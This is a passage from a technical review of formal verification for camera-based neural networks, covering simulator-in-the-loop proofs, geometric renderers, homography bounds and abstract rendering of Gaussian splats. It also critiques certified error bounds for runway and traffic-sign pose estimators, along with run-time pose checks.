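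Raising the pixel limit ε until the set includes such images doesn't work. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by 0.5, the set around any image includes a uniformly grey one, in which no detector could find a runway. No value of ε corresponds to heavy rain either, because a drop on the lens changes some pixels completely and bends or blurs the scene behind it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* argues that a large enough set of pixel changes may contain the views from other camera positions, but that the bounds over such a set are too loose to prove robustness.

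A proof about "every image that contains a pedestrian" needs a formula for that set of images. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) point out in *CAMUS* that nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one for every kind of weather, light and camera angle. A formula that could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, and where, would itself be a perfect detector, so nobody would need to train a network.

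### Putting the simulator inside the formula

Girard-Satabin and colleagues get around the missing definition by starting from the scene instead of the image. A simulator g takes a list of parameters s, such as the weather, the shape of the road and the positions of any pedestrians, and produces the image g(s). For a network N, the property to prove is

for every s in S: Φ(s, N(g(s))),

where S contains every scene the simulator can produce, and Φ compares the network's answer with the scene. The correct answer is now available, because s already contains the pedestrians' positions. A typical requirement is ‖s − N(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, restricted to the parameters that matter. If s is the camera's pose, this is a pose-region guarantee.

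The team tested the idea on a toy problem. Their simulator draws one-pixel obstacles on a black image, and a small network has to raise an alarm if any of them is in the bottom half. For images of 7 by 7 pixels, one solver proved in 434 seconds that the network never misses an obstacle, and three others ran out of time after an hour. The simulator could produce only 19,650 different images of that size, so running the network on all of them would have been quicker. The team left translating a realistic driving simulator into logical formulas for future work.

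In such a proof, a "pedestrian" is whatever the simulator draws as one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulator to be realistic and to cover varied situations, but there is no formula for either requirement, so the specification problem has moved from the image to the simulator. This is still progress, since engineers can inspect and correct a simulator. They then need a g simple enough for a proof and close enough to a real camera.

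### Building the image from geometry

For flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings and traffic signs, geometry alone can provide g. In a pinhole camera, light from each point of the object travels in a straight line through a tiny hole to the sensor. It is easier to picture the sensor in front of the hole, at the focal length f, because the image is then the right way up. Suppose a point is X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead. Its line of light crosses the sensor at some sideways distance x. The small triangle with sides x and f has the same shape as the large one with sides X and Z, so

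x/f = X/Z, and therefore x = f·X/Z.

The same argument gives the vertical position. Dividing the focal length by the size of a pixel gives f in pixels. For example, the camera Santa Cruz and colleagues used has an 8 mm lens and pixels 0.015 mm wide, so f is about 533 pixels.

Their geometric generative model turns this formula into a complete renderer. It needs no training because all its parameters come from the camera and the object's measurements. The model represents the object as a set of convex polygons in one plane. For a given pose, it rotates and shifts every corner into the camera's coordinates, then projects it. Straight edges stay straight under this projection, so the projected corners determine the whole shape.

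The model then decides for every pixel whether it lies inside the projected polygon. For an edge from corner A to corner B and a pixel q, it computes the cross product

C = (B_x − A_x)(q_y − A_y) − (B_y − A_y)(q_x − A_x),

which is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other. Going around the polygon, a pixel is inside if all the cross products have the same sign. Take a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The pixel (1, 1) gives 4, 8 and 4, so it is inside. The pixel (3, 3) gives 12, −8 and 12, so it is outside.

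A network can carry out this test with ReLUs. The signs agree exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. For (1, 1), both are 16, but for (3, 3), they are 32 and 16. Two ReLUs compute an absolute value, since |C| = max(C, 0) + max(−C, 0). A final threshold sets the pixel to 1 if the two values match and to 0 otherwise.

The last step combines the polygons, pixel by pixel. The union of two binary images is min(1, I₁ + I₂), and their intersection is max(0, I₁ + I₂ − 1). Keeping the pixels that belong to exactly one of two polygons cuts a hole in a shape, as in the digit 0. The runway markings consist of 19 polygons with 76 corners in total, and the model draws them at 640 by 480 pixels in about 31 milliseconds. An ordinary renderer could produce the same pictures, but every operation in this one can be analyzed, and Santa Cruz and colleagues use this to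 train a pose estimator with a certified error bound.

### Event cameras and binary images

The model's images are binary, so Santa Cruz and colleagues needed a real camera whose output they could reduce to black and white. They chose an event camera, in which each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when its brightness changes, rather than at fixed times. When the camera moves, most signals come from the edges of objects and few from evenly lit surfaces. The team collected these signals over 100-millisecond windows, averaged ten of the resulting frames, applied a threshold to make each pixel black or white, and deleted small specks.

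Binary images make the task much simpler. A model of colour images would have to include the position of the sun, the haze, the exposure and the age of the paint. In a binary image only the geometry matters, as long as the threshold separates the markings from the background. Binary images also make it easy to check whether two poses look the same, by testing whether their images match in every pixel.

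However, the proof begins after the thresholding. If a shadow or wet asphalt changes which pixels pass the threshold, the image no longer matches the model. The guarantee tolerates a limited number of wrong pixels, wherever they are, but Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a large obstruction or a general change in lighting can exceed the limit. Even in their laboratory, corners in the real images were up to about 3 pixels from their modelled positions. If an edge 200 pixels long is 3 pixels out of place, 600 pixels are wrong. Speed could also be a problem, because if the ten windows follow one another, each binary image uses a full second of data, in which an airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels 70 metres.

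### Moving the camera around one real photograph

Another approach keeps the real colours and calculates how a photograph would change if the camera had been in a slightly different pose. Two photographs of the same flat surface are related by a homography, which moves the point (u₀, v₀) to

u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃)/(h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃),

with a similar formula for v. The coefficients follow from the focal length, the camera's movement and the position of the surface. The division produces the perspective effect, which shifts and rotations within the image can't reproduce.

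The method in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* finds a pixel's value in the new view by applying the homography backwards and blending the four pixels nearest to the resulting point in the photograph. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in the middle column takes its value from a point f·tan ψ pixels to the side. As ψ grows, that point moves across the photograph, and the pixel may go from black to white to grey.

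The method samples this curve and fits straight lines below and above it. The curve might still cross a line between two samples, so the method uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how far it could cross and moves the lines outwards by that amount, which makes the bounds sound. A verifier receives such lines for every pixel, all depending on the same angle, so it doesn't have to treat the pixels as independent.

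The tests used 100 images for each of several networks from the verification competition. On handwritten digits, the verifier certified 76% of the images for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. On traffic signs, it certified no images for any of six movements, each of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre. Of those 600 runs, 178 timed out without establishing whether the network could fail.

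The runway classifier's certified share is only 16% under shifts of 10 centimetres, even though, with the LARD 2.0 camera, such a shift moves a runway 1,000 metres away by less than a tenth of a pixel. The classifier may really be that sensitive, but some of the failures to certify could also come from combinations of pixel values that the lines allow but no camera position produces.

The method assumes that the scene is flat and unobstructed and that the lens distortion is known. Pure rotations don't need the flatness assumption, because objects at different distances shift relative to one another only when the camera changes position. The light and weather stay as they were in the photograph, and moving closer adds no new detail. The guarantee therefore covers small movements around one recorded view.

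### Rendering a reconstructed scene

Scenes with depth need a full three-dimensional model. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software can learn the blobs from ordinary photographs. To draw an image, the renderer projects each blob onto the image, computes its opacity at each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

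Abstract rendering performs the same steps for a range of camera poses at once. It uses CROWN to replace each operation with linear upper and lower bounds, and ends with a lowest and a highest possible colour for every pixel. Two operations needed special treatment. Inverting the matrix that describes a blob's shape gives very loose bounds when a divisor may be close to zero, so Li and colleagues replace most of the division with a series of additions and multiplications and bound the remainder. Sorting the blobs by distance is difficult because a small camera movement can change their order, so they compare the blobs in pairs instead, which gives the same image but tighter bounds.

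The result is sound, but it can be very loose. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest colour of a pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. The sampled gap comes from random poses in the same range, so the true gap is at least that large.

| Scene | Camera movement, in scene units or radians | Image size | Proven gap | Sampled gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
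| Simulated airport | Rotation of 0.001 about one axis | 160 × 160 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 min |
| Simulated airport | Shift of 0.5 in any direction | 160 × 160 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 20 min |
| Real garden | Shift of 0.05 along one axis | 100 × 100 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 5 min |
| Real tree stump | Shift of 0.002 in any direction | 200 × 200 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10 min |

In the garden, the gap between the proven bounds for the average pixel is nearly two thirds of the gap between black and white. Splitting the range of poses into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. If each piece covered 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) either way in roll, pitch and yaw, covering one degree either way would take 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 pieces. At 20 minutes each, that is about 81 days for a single camera position.

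### Learning to imitate the camera

A neural network can also learn to produce the image from the vehicle's state. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, to do this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that account for other differences between images. Joining the GAN to the controller gives one network with only four inputs, which a verifier can handle much more easily than a network with one input per pixel.

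This required drastic simplifications. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) report in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the images were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and that a smaller network that imitates the GAN replaced it. The two extra numbers also have no physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't show which kinds of weather or light it covers.

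In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the extra numbers, so each state produces exactly one image. They train this "world model" to match real frames most closely in the regions that affect the controller, and to make the controller act as it would on the real frame. Across four simulated tasks, the proven range for how well the system meets its safety requirement was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

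Narrower limits don't necessarily mean a better model of the camera. In the braking task, the limits were almost four times narrower, but the vehicle's simulated path was only slightly closer to the path with the original camera images (an average error of 4.45% instead of 5.26%). The limits are narrower partly because the proof covers fewer images. If the model always gives the same image for a given state, the proof doesn't cover any changes in light or weather.

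In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restore the variation by adding inputs that people can interpret. These are physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own range. On colour driving images of 32 by 32 pixels, their model with 29,000 parameters scored 0.823 for structural similarity to unseen frames, where 1 is a perfect match. A GAN with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489. The team then used the new model in place of the camera to check whether a car brakes safely from 10,000 small ranges of starting distance and speed. They proved that it does for 47% of the ranges and found failures in another 35%. The rest were undecided after 550 hours on a graphics processor.

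This is probably the most promising way to bring weather into a proof, but the proof still covers only the model of the camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces, and Geng and colleagues say much the same about theirs. If someone could prove a limit on how much the model's image can differ from the real one, a limit on the network's sensitivity would extend the certificate to the real camera. So far there are only average errors on held-out frames from simulators. Calibration on real images can narrow the gap, but only statistically.

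*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) cites track tests by Daniel Fremont and colleagues in support of simulation. In those tests, 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. This level of agreement is useful for finding faults, but it is a problem for a guarantee because about one in fifteen safe results didn't carry over to the track.

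### Poses that no network can tell apart

Even a perfect model of the camera leaves a limit that better training can't remove. Take a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a runway 45 metres wide. From 3,000 metres away, the runway is 2,000 × 45/3,000 = 30 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel of error in that width shifts the calculated distance by about 100 metres. In general, for a runway of width W at distance Z, the shift per pixel is roughly

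Z²/(f·W),

so it grows with the square of the distance.

Rounding to whole pixels is enough to cause such an error. Every distance between about 2,951 and 3,051 metres gives a width that rounds to 30 pixels. An estimator that receives only this width must return the same distance for all of them, so it is wrong by at least 50 metres at one end of the range. Likewise, if two poses a distance D apart produce the same image, any network gives the same answer for both, and at least one of its errors is D/2 or more. A full image contains more information than one width, because slanted edges cross many rows of pixels and grey levels show where an edge falls within a pixel. These details reduce D, but there are finitely many possible images and infinitely many poses, so some poses must still share an image.

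Habeeb and colleagues use this fact. They divide space into regions in which the camera records exactly the same image, so the controller must give the same command throughout each region. Their method can then check a vehicle's path region by region, in scenes of around 100 triangles and with a camera that always points the same way. For pose estimation, the size of these regions limits the accuracy.

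Santa Cruz and colleagues express this limit as δ-identifiability. A camera model g is δ-identifiable over a region of poses if, for any two poses ξ₁ and ξ₂ in it,

g(ξ₁) = g(ξ₂) implies ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖ ≤ δ.

To estimate δ, Santa Cruz and colleagues drew 1.58 million views of a traffic sign and 5.83 million of scaled-down runway markings, on a grid with steps of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. No two images were identical, so they set δ to zero. That seems too optimistic. The grid can't reveal poses a millimetre apart that share an image, and it doesn't rule out matches between distant poses that lie off the grid. Sampling can only give a lower limit on δ, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. They outline a way to calculate an upper limit from how fast the projected corners move, but they didn't use it.

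Symmetric objects can make δ very large. The traffic sign in these experiments is an equilateral triangle with its corners cut off that looks the same after a 120-degree turn. Four standard geometric methods that had to choose between these orientations had maximum rotation errors of 66 to 82 degrees. Santa Cruz and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by limiting the range of camera angles so only one of the matching orientations is allowed.

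The outline of a runway is a rectangle, which looks the same after half a turn, so no network can tell from the outline alone which end the aircraft is approaching. The painted numbers and stripes identify the end, but only if the camera can resolve them. A threshold stripe is about 1.8 metres wide, so at 3,000 metres it spans only 1.2 pixels in the example above. In the runway images of Santa Cruz and colleagues, neighbouring markings often merged, and a typical image showed 12 separate shapes instead of 19. At long range, the aircraft therefore needs another source of information, such as a compass, to tell which end it is.

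## Training a pose estimator with a certified error bound

A network can learn to estimate poses from images generated by the geometric model, without any photographs. The model also lets engineers try to bound the network's error, even at poses it never trained on. One method adds a filter to an ordinary network and overrides its output when necessary. A later method is meant to certify the trained network itself.

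### Overruling an ordinary network

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) describes an aircraft's state by its sideways position, height, distance along the runway and pitch. It represents the runway as its two edge lines. The camera image is binary and contains the runway plus anything else in view. The method divides the possible states into small cells and prepares two filters for each cell.

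The first filter is a mask that keeps only the pixels the runway could occupy when seen from anywhere in the cell. The method uses limits on how much the state can change each pixel of the geometric model to calculate which pixels must stay at 0 throughout the cell. The mask may be larger than necessary, but it never cuts off part of the runway.

The second filter checks whether the remaining pixels look like a runway edge seen from that cell. It uses the Hough transform, which describes a straight line by its distance from the image's origin and the angle of the perpendicular to it. Each cell allows only a limited range of distances and angles, and the filter accepts the image only if it exactly matches a line in that range.

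The cell that passes both filters is the certified set of states. A trained network of any design then estimates the state from the masked image. The system uses this estimate if it lies inside the cell, and otherwise returns the centre of the cell.

The error bound comes from the size of the cell. The two ends of an edge line have four coordinates in the image, and within a cell each coordinate can differ from its central value by at most r. Two states in the same cell therefore differ by at most 2r in each coordinate, which makes a Euclidean distance of at most √4 · 2r = 4r. Let L_h be the largest factor by which the conversion from image coordinates back to a state can magnify a difference. Then

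error ≤ 4 · L_h · r.

The proof needs two assumptions about the clutter, meaning everything in the image other than the runway. The clutter must not look like a runway, and it must not touch any pixel that the runway could occupy from the true cell.

The centre of the cell satisfies this bound without the trained network, so the network adds nothing to the guarantee and can only make the answer more accurate within the cell. A tighter guarantee requires smaller cells, and halving their width in all four dimensions produces 16 times as many. Santa Cruz and Shoukry needed about 20 minutes of computing per cell, or 9 hours for 27 cells.

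They tested the filter on 1,320 frames from an event camera pointed at a model runway 0.2 metres wide and 0.3 metres long. In one frame, a standard Hough transform without the masks found several false lines, while the new filter picked out the runway. However, the paper reports the error for only two frames, 0.0777 and 0.045, in a unit that mixes metres and radians. It gives no value for L_h, so the size of the certified bound is unknown. The tested states cover only 0.2 metres in height, 0.2 metres in distance and 0.2 radians in pitch. If all of these states are equally likely, always guessing the middle of the range would give an average error of about 0.096. In these tests, they also chose the cell with the smallest mismatch, whereas the theorem requires a mismatch of zero.

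### Training on generated images

In the 2026 paper, Santa Cruz and colleagues attach the guarantee to the trained network. Their set-up resembles an autoencoder in reverse. The geometric model g turns a pose into an image, and a network N learns to turn the image back into the pose. Training draws random poses ξ from the region of interest, renders each one and reduces

‖ξ − N(g(ξ))‖,

the distance between the true and the estimated pose. The supply of training images is unlimited, and each comes with an exact label. Regularisation during training limits how strongly the network can react to a change in the image.

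After training, the team evaluates the network at every point of a regular grid over the region and records the largest error, ε. This tests the network only at the grid points, and the theorem is meant to extend the result to all the poses between them.

### From the grid to every pose

The theorem covers images that contain nothing but the target. For every pose ξ in the region, it states that

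‖ξ − N(g(ξ))‖ ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here η is the step size of the grid. L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the geometric model, which limits how much the image changes when the camera moves. L₂ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, which limits how much the estimate changes when the image does. The identifiability limit δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image.

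The proof compares the true pose ξ with a nearby grid pose ξ′, at most η away. The network's error at ξ is at most the sum of three distances:

- from the estimate at ξ to the estimate at ξ′
- from the estimate at ξ′ to ξ′ itself, which is at most ε because the team tested that point
- from ξ′ to ξ, which is at most η.

Only the first distance still needs a bound. The image at ξ may have come from another pose up to δ away, so the pose that produced it is at most δ + η from ξ′. The two images then differ by at most L₁(δ + η), and the two estimates by at most L₂ times that. The bounds on the distances add up to L₁L₂(δ + η) + ε + η, which is slightly smaller than the bound in the theorem.

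For the traffic sign, the grid step is 50 millimetres, the product L₁L₂ is 0.1651 and the largest position error on the grid is 375.4 millimetres. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to zero, so the certified bound on the position error is

50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 = 433.7 mm.

Extending the guarantee from the 1.58 million tested poses to the infinitely many untested ones adds only 58.3 millimetres, or 16%, to the network's worst error on the tested poses. The resulting bound is slightly larger than the sign's width of 406 millimetres.

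The scaled-down runway markings measure 0.3 by 0.1 metres. For these, the certified bounds are 2,033 millimetres in position and 31.5 degrees in rotation.

Wrong pixels add at most L₂n̄ to the error bound, where n̄² is the maximum number of pixels that differ from the ideal image. This is because the Euclidean distance between the two images is at most n̄, so the estimate changes by at most L₂n̄. The paper uses L₁ = 1, which gives L₂ = 0.1651 for the sign. With 600 wrong pixels, n̄ is about 24.5 and the bound grows by only 4 millimetres, provided L₂ is correct.

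### Detecting the target by finding a matching pose

The theorem assumes that the target is in the image. If it isn't, the network still returns a pose, but it is meaningless. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore add a detector that checks the estimated pose by rendering the target at that pose.

The detector runs the network to estimate the target's pose. If the target is present, the theorem guarantees that its true pose lies within the certified distance of this estimate. The detector covers that neighbourhood with a fine grid, renders the target at each grid pose and compares each rendered image with the camera image. It reports that the target is present if any rendered image matches in every pixel, and absent otherwise.

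The paper proves two properties of this procedure. It is sound because a reported target always comes with a pose that reproduces the image. A different object with exactly the same outline would also pass, but random clutter would not. The procedure is also supposed to be complete, meaning it never misses a target that is present. This requires a grid step h smaller than 1/L₁. Some grid pose then lies within h of the true pose, and its image differs from the camera image by less than L₁ · h < 1. Different binary images differ by at least one pixel, so these two must be identical, and the detector finds the match.

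With noise, the detector accepts any rendered image within a tolerance τ of the camera image, where τ must be at least L₁h plus the noise limit. A larger τ prevents misses but makes the detector accept more false targets.

The search would be very slow at the sign's certified error. With L₁ = 1 per millimetre, the grid step must be under a millimetre. Even with the angles fixed, a ball with a radius of 433.7 millimetres contains about 340 million positions on a 1-millimetre grid. The geometric model renders 287 images of the sign per second, so rendering one for each position would take about two weeks. In practice, the images have to be rendered in advance and the region has to be small.

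### Masks against clutter

Real scenes contain other objects, which would make exact matching fail. The 2026 method keeps the idea of masks from 2023. It divides the pose region into cells and gives each cell a mask of every pixel that is on in at least one image from that cell. It applies each mask to the camera image, and a separate detector examines what remains.

If the true pose lies in a cell, that cell's mask keeps every pixel of the target. The mask removes clutter outside it, and the proof assumes that the clutter inside stays below the noise limit. If there is no clutter inside the mask, the theorem guarantees exactly one detection, with a pose within the certified bound. Otherwise, it guarantees a list of candidates, at least one of which is within the bound plus the noise term. The system needs another rule to choose among them, such as taking the closest object.

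Larger cells have larger masks, which let in more clutter, but smaller cells require more masks and detectors. Taxiways, lights and other painted markings surround a runway, so the assumption about clutter could easily fail at a real airport.

Guaranteeing a single detection also requires that a target seen from one cell never produce the same image as a target seen from another. This can't hold at the border between two cells, because two very close poses on either side usually produce the same binary image, which both detectors should accept. The consequence is mild, since the two answers would normally be close together.

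A more serious difference from 2023 is how the masks are made. Santa Cruz and Shoukry calculated which pixels could never turn on, so their masks were certain to be large enough. The later method renders images at grid points and combines them. If the runway covers a pixel only at poses between grid points, the mask deletes that pixel.

### Comparison with geometric solvers

Engineers can also estimate poses with ordinary geometry. A solver matches several points in the image with known points on the target and calculates the pose that fits best. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their network with five such methods. Three are standard solvers (EPnP, P3P and IPPE). The fourth combines IPPE with RANSAC, a procedure that discards badly matched points. The fifth, homography decomposition, recovers the position only up to an unknown scale.

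On the sign, the first four solvers resolved between 70.3% and 85.9% of the poses, and homography decomposition resolved 11.4%. The network returned an answer every time, but the solvers were usually far more accurate when they succeeded. IPPE with RANSAC had a median position error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57.3 millimetres for the network.

For the runway, the team tried two ways of finding points. One uses four points on the outline of the markings, and the other uses the centres of the separate markings. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 random poses that each method resolved.

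| Method | Four outline points | Centres of markings |
|---|---|---|
| EPnP | 76.3 | 49.2 |
| P3P | 72.2 | 54.7 |
| IPPE | 68.5 | 93.9 |
| IPPE with RANSAC | 72.2 | 89.4 |
| Homography decomposition | 0 | 0 |

Using more points helped IPPE but hurt the other two solvers, because the centre of several merged markings doesn't correspond to anything on the real runway. With the centres of the markings, IPPE with RANSAC had median errors of 22.9 millimetres and 0.87 degrees, and worst errors of 1,418.8 millimetres and 23.05 degrees. The network's worst rotation error was 17.83 degrees, lower than any solver's.

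The network's 100% is weak evidence in its favor, because a network outputs six numbers whatever the image contains. When a solver returns nothing, the pilot or flight computer can at least switch to another source. The network's advantage in worst-case rotation error is better evidence, although for the sign much of that advantage comes from the restricted range of camera angles.

### The test with a real camera

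The real-camera experiment uses the runway target, with the same range of poses and the same number of cells and frames as in 2023. The camera is 0.8 to 1.0 metres high and 1.6 to 1.8 metres away, its pitch varies by 0.2 radians, and its sideways position is fixed. The paper shows 12 of the 1,320 frames. In these, the masks remove the clutter and the errors stay within the certified bounds.

This provides little information about the bounds, because any two poses in the range are at most 283 millimetres and about 11.5 degrees apart. Even a pose chosen at random from the range would have errors within the bounds of 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees. In its conclusion, the paper makes only the more cautious claim that all errors on synthetic images remained within the bounds.

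The network itself is fast enough to keep up with the camera, which delivers a frame every 40 milliseconds. It processes the masked images from all 27 cells in 4.2 milliseconds as a batch, or in about 18 milliseconds one after another. These times don't include the search for a matching pose.

### A bound weaker than a constant guess

A simple way to judge a certified bound is to compare it with the worst-case error of a program that outputs the centre of the pose region for every image. That error is the distance from the centre to the farthest pose in the region. For the runway target, it is about 1,637 millimetres and 20 degrees, based on the region's limits.

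The certified bounds for the trained network are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees. The program that doesn't use the image therefore has tighter bounds, by about 20% in position and more than a third in rotation. Santa Cruz and colleagues don't make this comparison, though Ladner and colleagues guard against the same problem in their own method by preferring smaller pose sets.

A guarantee concerns the worst case, and there the theorem adds almost nothing to the assumption that the aircraft is somewhere in the region. Even the worst rotation error in the random tests, 17.83 degrees, is only slightly below the 20 degrees of the constant guess. When the estimate lies near one end of the region, though, the limit of 2,033 millimetres does rule out poses at the other end. The network must also be much more accurate than the constant guess on typical images, since its results would otherwise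 not be worth comparing with those of geometric solvers.

If the 0.3-metre side of the markings in the scale model represents a runway 45 metres wide, the model is at 1:150 scale, and 2,033 millimetres corresponds to 305 metres at full size.

### A smooth limit on an image that jumps

The theorem relies on L₁, the Lipschitz constant of the geometric model, which the paper sets to 1 without deriving it. This is a more serious problem than the loose numbers, because the model's images are binary. As the camera moves, a pixel stays at 0 until an edge of the target reaches it and then jumps to 1. Two poses on either side of that jump can be a thousandth of a millimetre apart, yet their images differ by 1 at that pixel. The ratio of image change to pose change is then 1,000 per millimetre, and it grows without limit as the two poses move closer together.

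The detector's completeness proof shows that no finite value of L₁ can work. The proof relies on the claim that any two poses closer than 1/L₁ have identical images. If that were true, one could move between any two poses in steps shorter than 1/L₁ without changing the image. Every pose in the region would then give the same image, and nobody could estimate a pose from it.

The numbers are wrong at practical distances too. The sign is 356 millimetres high and appears about 95 pixels high from 2 metres away with this camera. If the camera moves 1 millimetre sideways, the sign shifts by 0.27 pixels in the image. This shift flips about 50 pixels along the sign's edges, averaging over the rows of the image, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is about 7. With L₁ = 1 per millimetre, that distance could be at most 1. Exact matching fails for the same reason. On a 1-millimetre grid,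 the nearest grid pose can be half a millimetre to the side, which leaves about 25 pixels that don't match.

Santa Cruz and colleagues know that the model rounds. They write that a one-to-one relation between poses and images is mathematically impossible, and they introduce δ to deal with this. They also divide the region into classes of poses that share an image, and argue that a fine enough grid will hit every class. However, δ doesn't solve the problem with L₁, which comes from neighbouring poses with different images, because δ only covers different poses with the same image. A fixed grid can also miss classes, because a class can be arbitrarily thin where the edges of the target cross several pixels at nearly the same pose.

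Finding no duplicates on a grid doesn't prove that δ is zero, but setting it to zero is harmless here because the bound doesn't need δ. If L₁ and L₂ were valid, the images at ξ and ξ′ would differ by at most L₁η, whether or not other poses share them, and the same three distances would add up to η(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε. Ambiguous views would increase ε, since the network can't be right about both poses. The proof therefore depends entirely on whether the two Lipschitz constants are valid.

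The product L₁L₂ gives another reason for doubt. It limits how far the estimate can move when the camera moves. With a value of 0.1651, moving the camera by 1,000 millimetres would shift the estimate by at most 165 millimetres. An accurate estimate has to move about as far as the camera does, so the product must be about 1 or more. Half the sign poses in the comparison had position errors of at most 57.3 millimetres. If the product were 0.1651, two such poses with the same camera angles could be no more than 137 millimetres apart, which is less than three steps of the grid. The estimator's true sensitivity is almost certainly higher. An earlier version of the paper reported a product of 6.45 for its estimator, and with that value the sign's bound would be 50 × 7.45 + 375.4 = 748 millimetres.

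The argument can probably be repaired. For each grid pose, one could calculate the largest number of pixels, m, that can change anywhere in the surrounding cell. The images then differ by at most √m, and the error is at most

L₂√m + η + ε,

with no need for L₁. The reachability analysis from 2023 already identifies pixels that stay off throughout a cell, and a similar calculation could find those that stay on. The new bound would be sound, provided L₂ is a proven upper limit for the network and η covers the distance to the nearest grid pose. It would probably also be larger than the published one.

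### The cost of six dimensions

A finer grid would reduce the number of pixels that can change within a cell, but a pose has six numbers, and the grid has to cover all their combinations. Ten values for each number make a million poses, and twenty make 64 million. Halving the step multiplies the work by 2⁶ = 64.

At 31 milliseconds per image, rendering the 5.83 million poses of the runway grid takes about 50 hours. Halving the step size would increase that to more than four months, and using a tenth of the step size would increase it to about 5,700 years. Lowering the resolution below 640 by 480 pixels hardly changes the rendering time. More processors would help because each image can be rendered independently, but most teams can't get a million times as many. The real-camera test avoided the problem by varying only three of the six pose numbers over a very small range.

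A finer grid can't remove the largest part of the error either. If it includes the old grid points, the worst error measured on it is at least as large as before. For the sign, the bound would still be at least 375.4 millimetres, and only a more accurate network could lower it.

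## Checking each estimate while the system runs

A run-time check only has to show that the estimate for the current image is right, whereas a fixed error bound for a trained estimator has to hold for every pose in a region. The check can therefore work without proving anything about the network, and one method doesn't use a network at all.

### Ruling out poses that contradict the image

Ladner and colleagues, like Santa Cruz and colleagues, work with binary images and flat, known targets, but they use only geometry. They do most of the computing in advance, dividing the space of possible poses into cells and calculating, for each cell, where every corner of the target could appear in the image. They then use these regions to build an enclosing image. Like the masks of Santa Cruz and Shoukry, it contains at least every pixel the target could cover from that cell.

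When a camera image arrives, the method discards every cell whose enclosing image doesn't cover all the pixels that are on. It also discards any cell with a corner region that contains none of these pixels. In synthetic landings, these two checks left about 30 to 40 cells out of 1,400 to 6,000.

The next step narrows the remaining cells. Take a cell in which the runway is 950 to 1,050 metres away and up to 2 metres to either side of the camera's axis. Let a and b be numbers between −1 and 1, so that the sideways offset is 2a metres and the distance is 1,000 + 50b metres. With the LARD 2.0 camera, the near corners of a 45-metre runway then appear at about

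left: −20 + 1.8a + b, right: 20 + 1.8a − b

pixels from the middle of the image. Suppose the image shows them at −20 and 20, each to within half a pixel. The left corner alone allows any distance in the cell, because a sideways shift can make up for it. But the same a and b have to explain both corners. Adding the two conditions gives |3.6a| ≤ 1, and subtracting them gives |2b| ≤ 1. The offset is therefore at most 0.56 metres, and the distance is between 975 and 1,025 metres. The full method uses six such variables and every corner of the target, and it widens each condition by the largest error the linear formulas can make.

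The noise model allows a limited number of wrong pixels but assumes that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edges. Ladner and colleagues justify this by pointing out that event cameras detect edges reliably. If worn paint or a shadow removes a corner from the image, the method may place that corner in a neighbouring pixel, and the resulting set can exclude the true pose. A single stray pixel outside the target could also eliminate the true cell, because the first test, as printed, discards a cell if even one pixel lies outside its enclosing image. A sound version has to tolerate as many stray pixels as the noise limit allows.

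### How much uncertainty remains

Ladner and colleagues tested the method on 100 random landing poses, with three different runway markings as targets, and on 138 real event-camera images of a traffic sign. The computed set contained the true pose every time. The table shows the average fraction of the six-dimensional pose region that remained, and the fraction of each side's length that would remain if the region had shrunk equally in every dimension.

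| Images | Target | Volume left | Each side, if shrunk evenly | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Digits "30" | 0.16% | 34% | 2.8 s |
| Synthetic | Letter R | 0.30% | 38% | 2.1 s |
| Synthetic | Stripes | 0.64% | 43% | 2.1 s |
| Real, unprocessed | Traffic sign | 5.54% | 62% | 3.4 s |
| Real, denoised | Traffic sign | 1.17% | 48% | 2.1 s |

A small volume can still leave a lot of uncertainty in each coordinate. If a set shrinks evenly to 1.17% of its original volume, each side is still about 48% of its original length, because 0.477⁶ ≈ 0.0117. In the traffic-sign test, each position coordinate had a range of 1 metre, so such a set would still be almost half a metre wide. In the synthetic landings, the distance had a range of 300 units, presumably metres, and even the best result would similarly leave a range of about 100. Real sets don't have to shrink evenly, so some coordinates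 may be much better known than others. The published bound for the trained runway estimator was worse than ignoring the image, but this method can't be, because its sets never extend beyond the original region.

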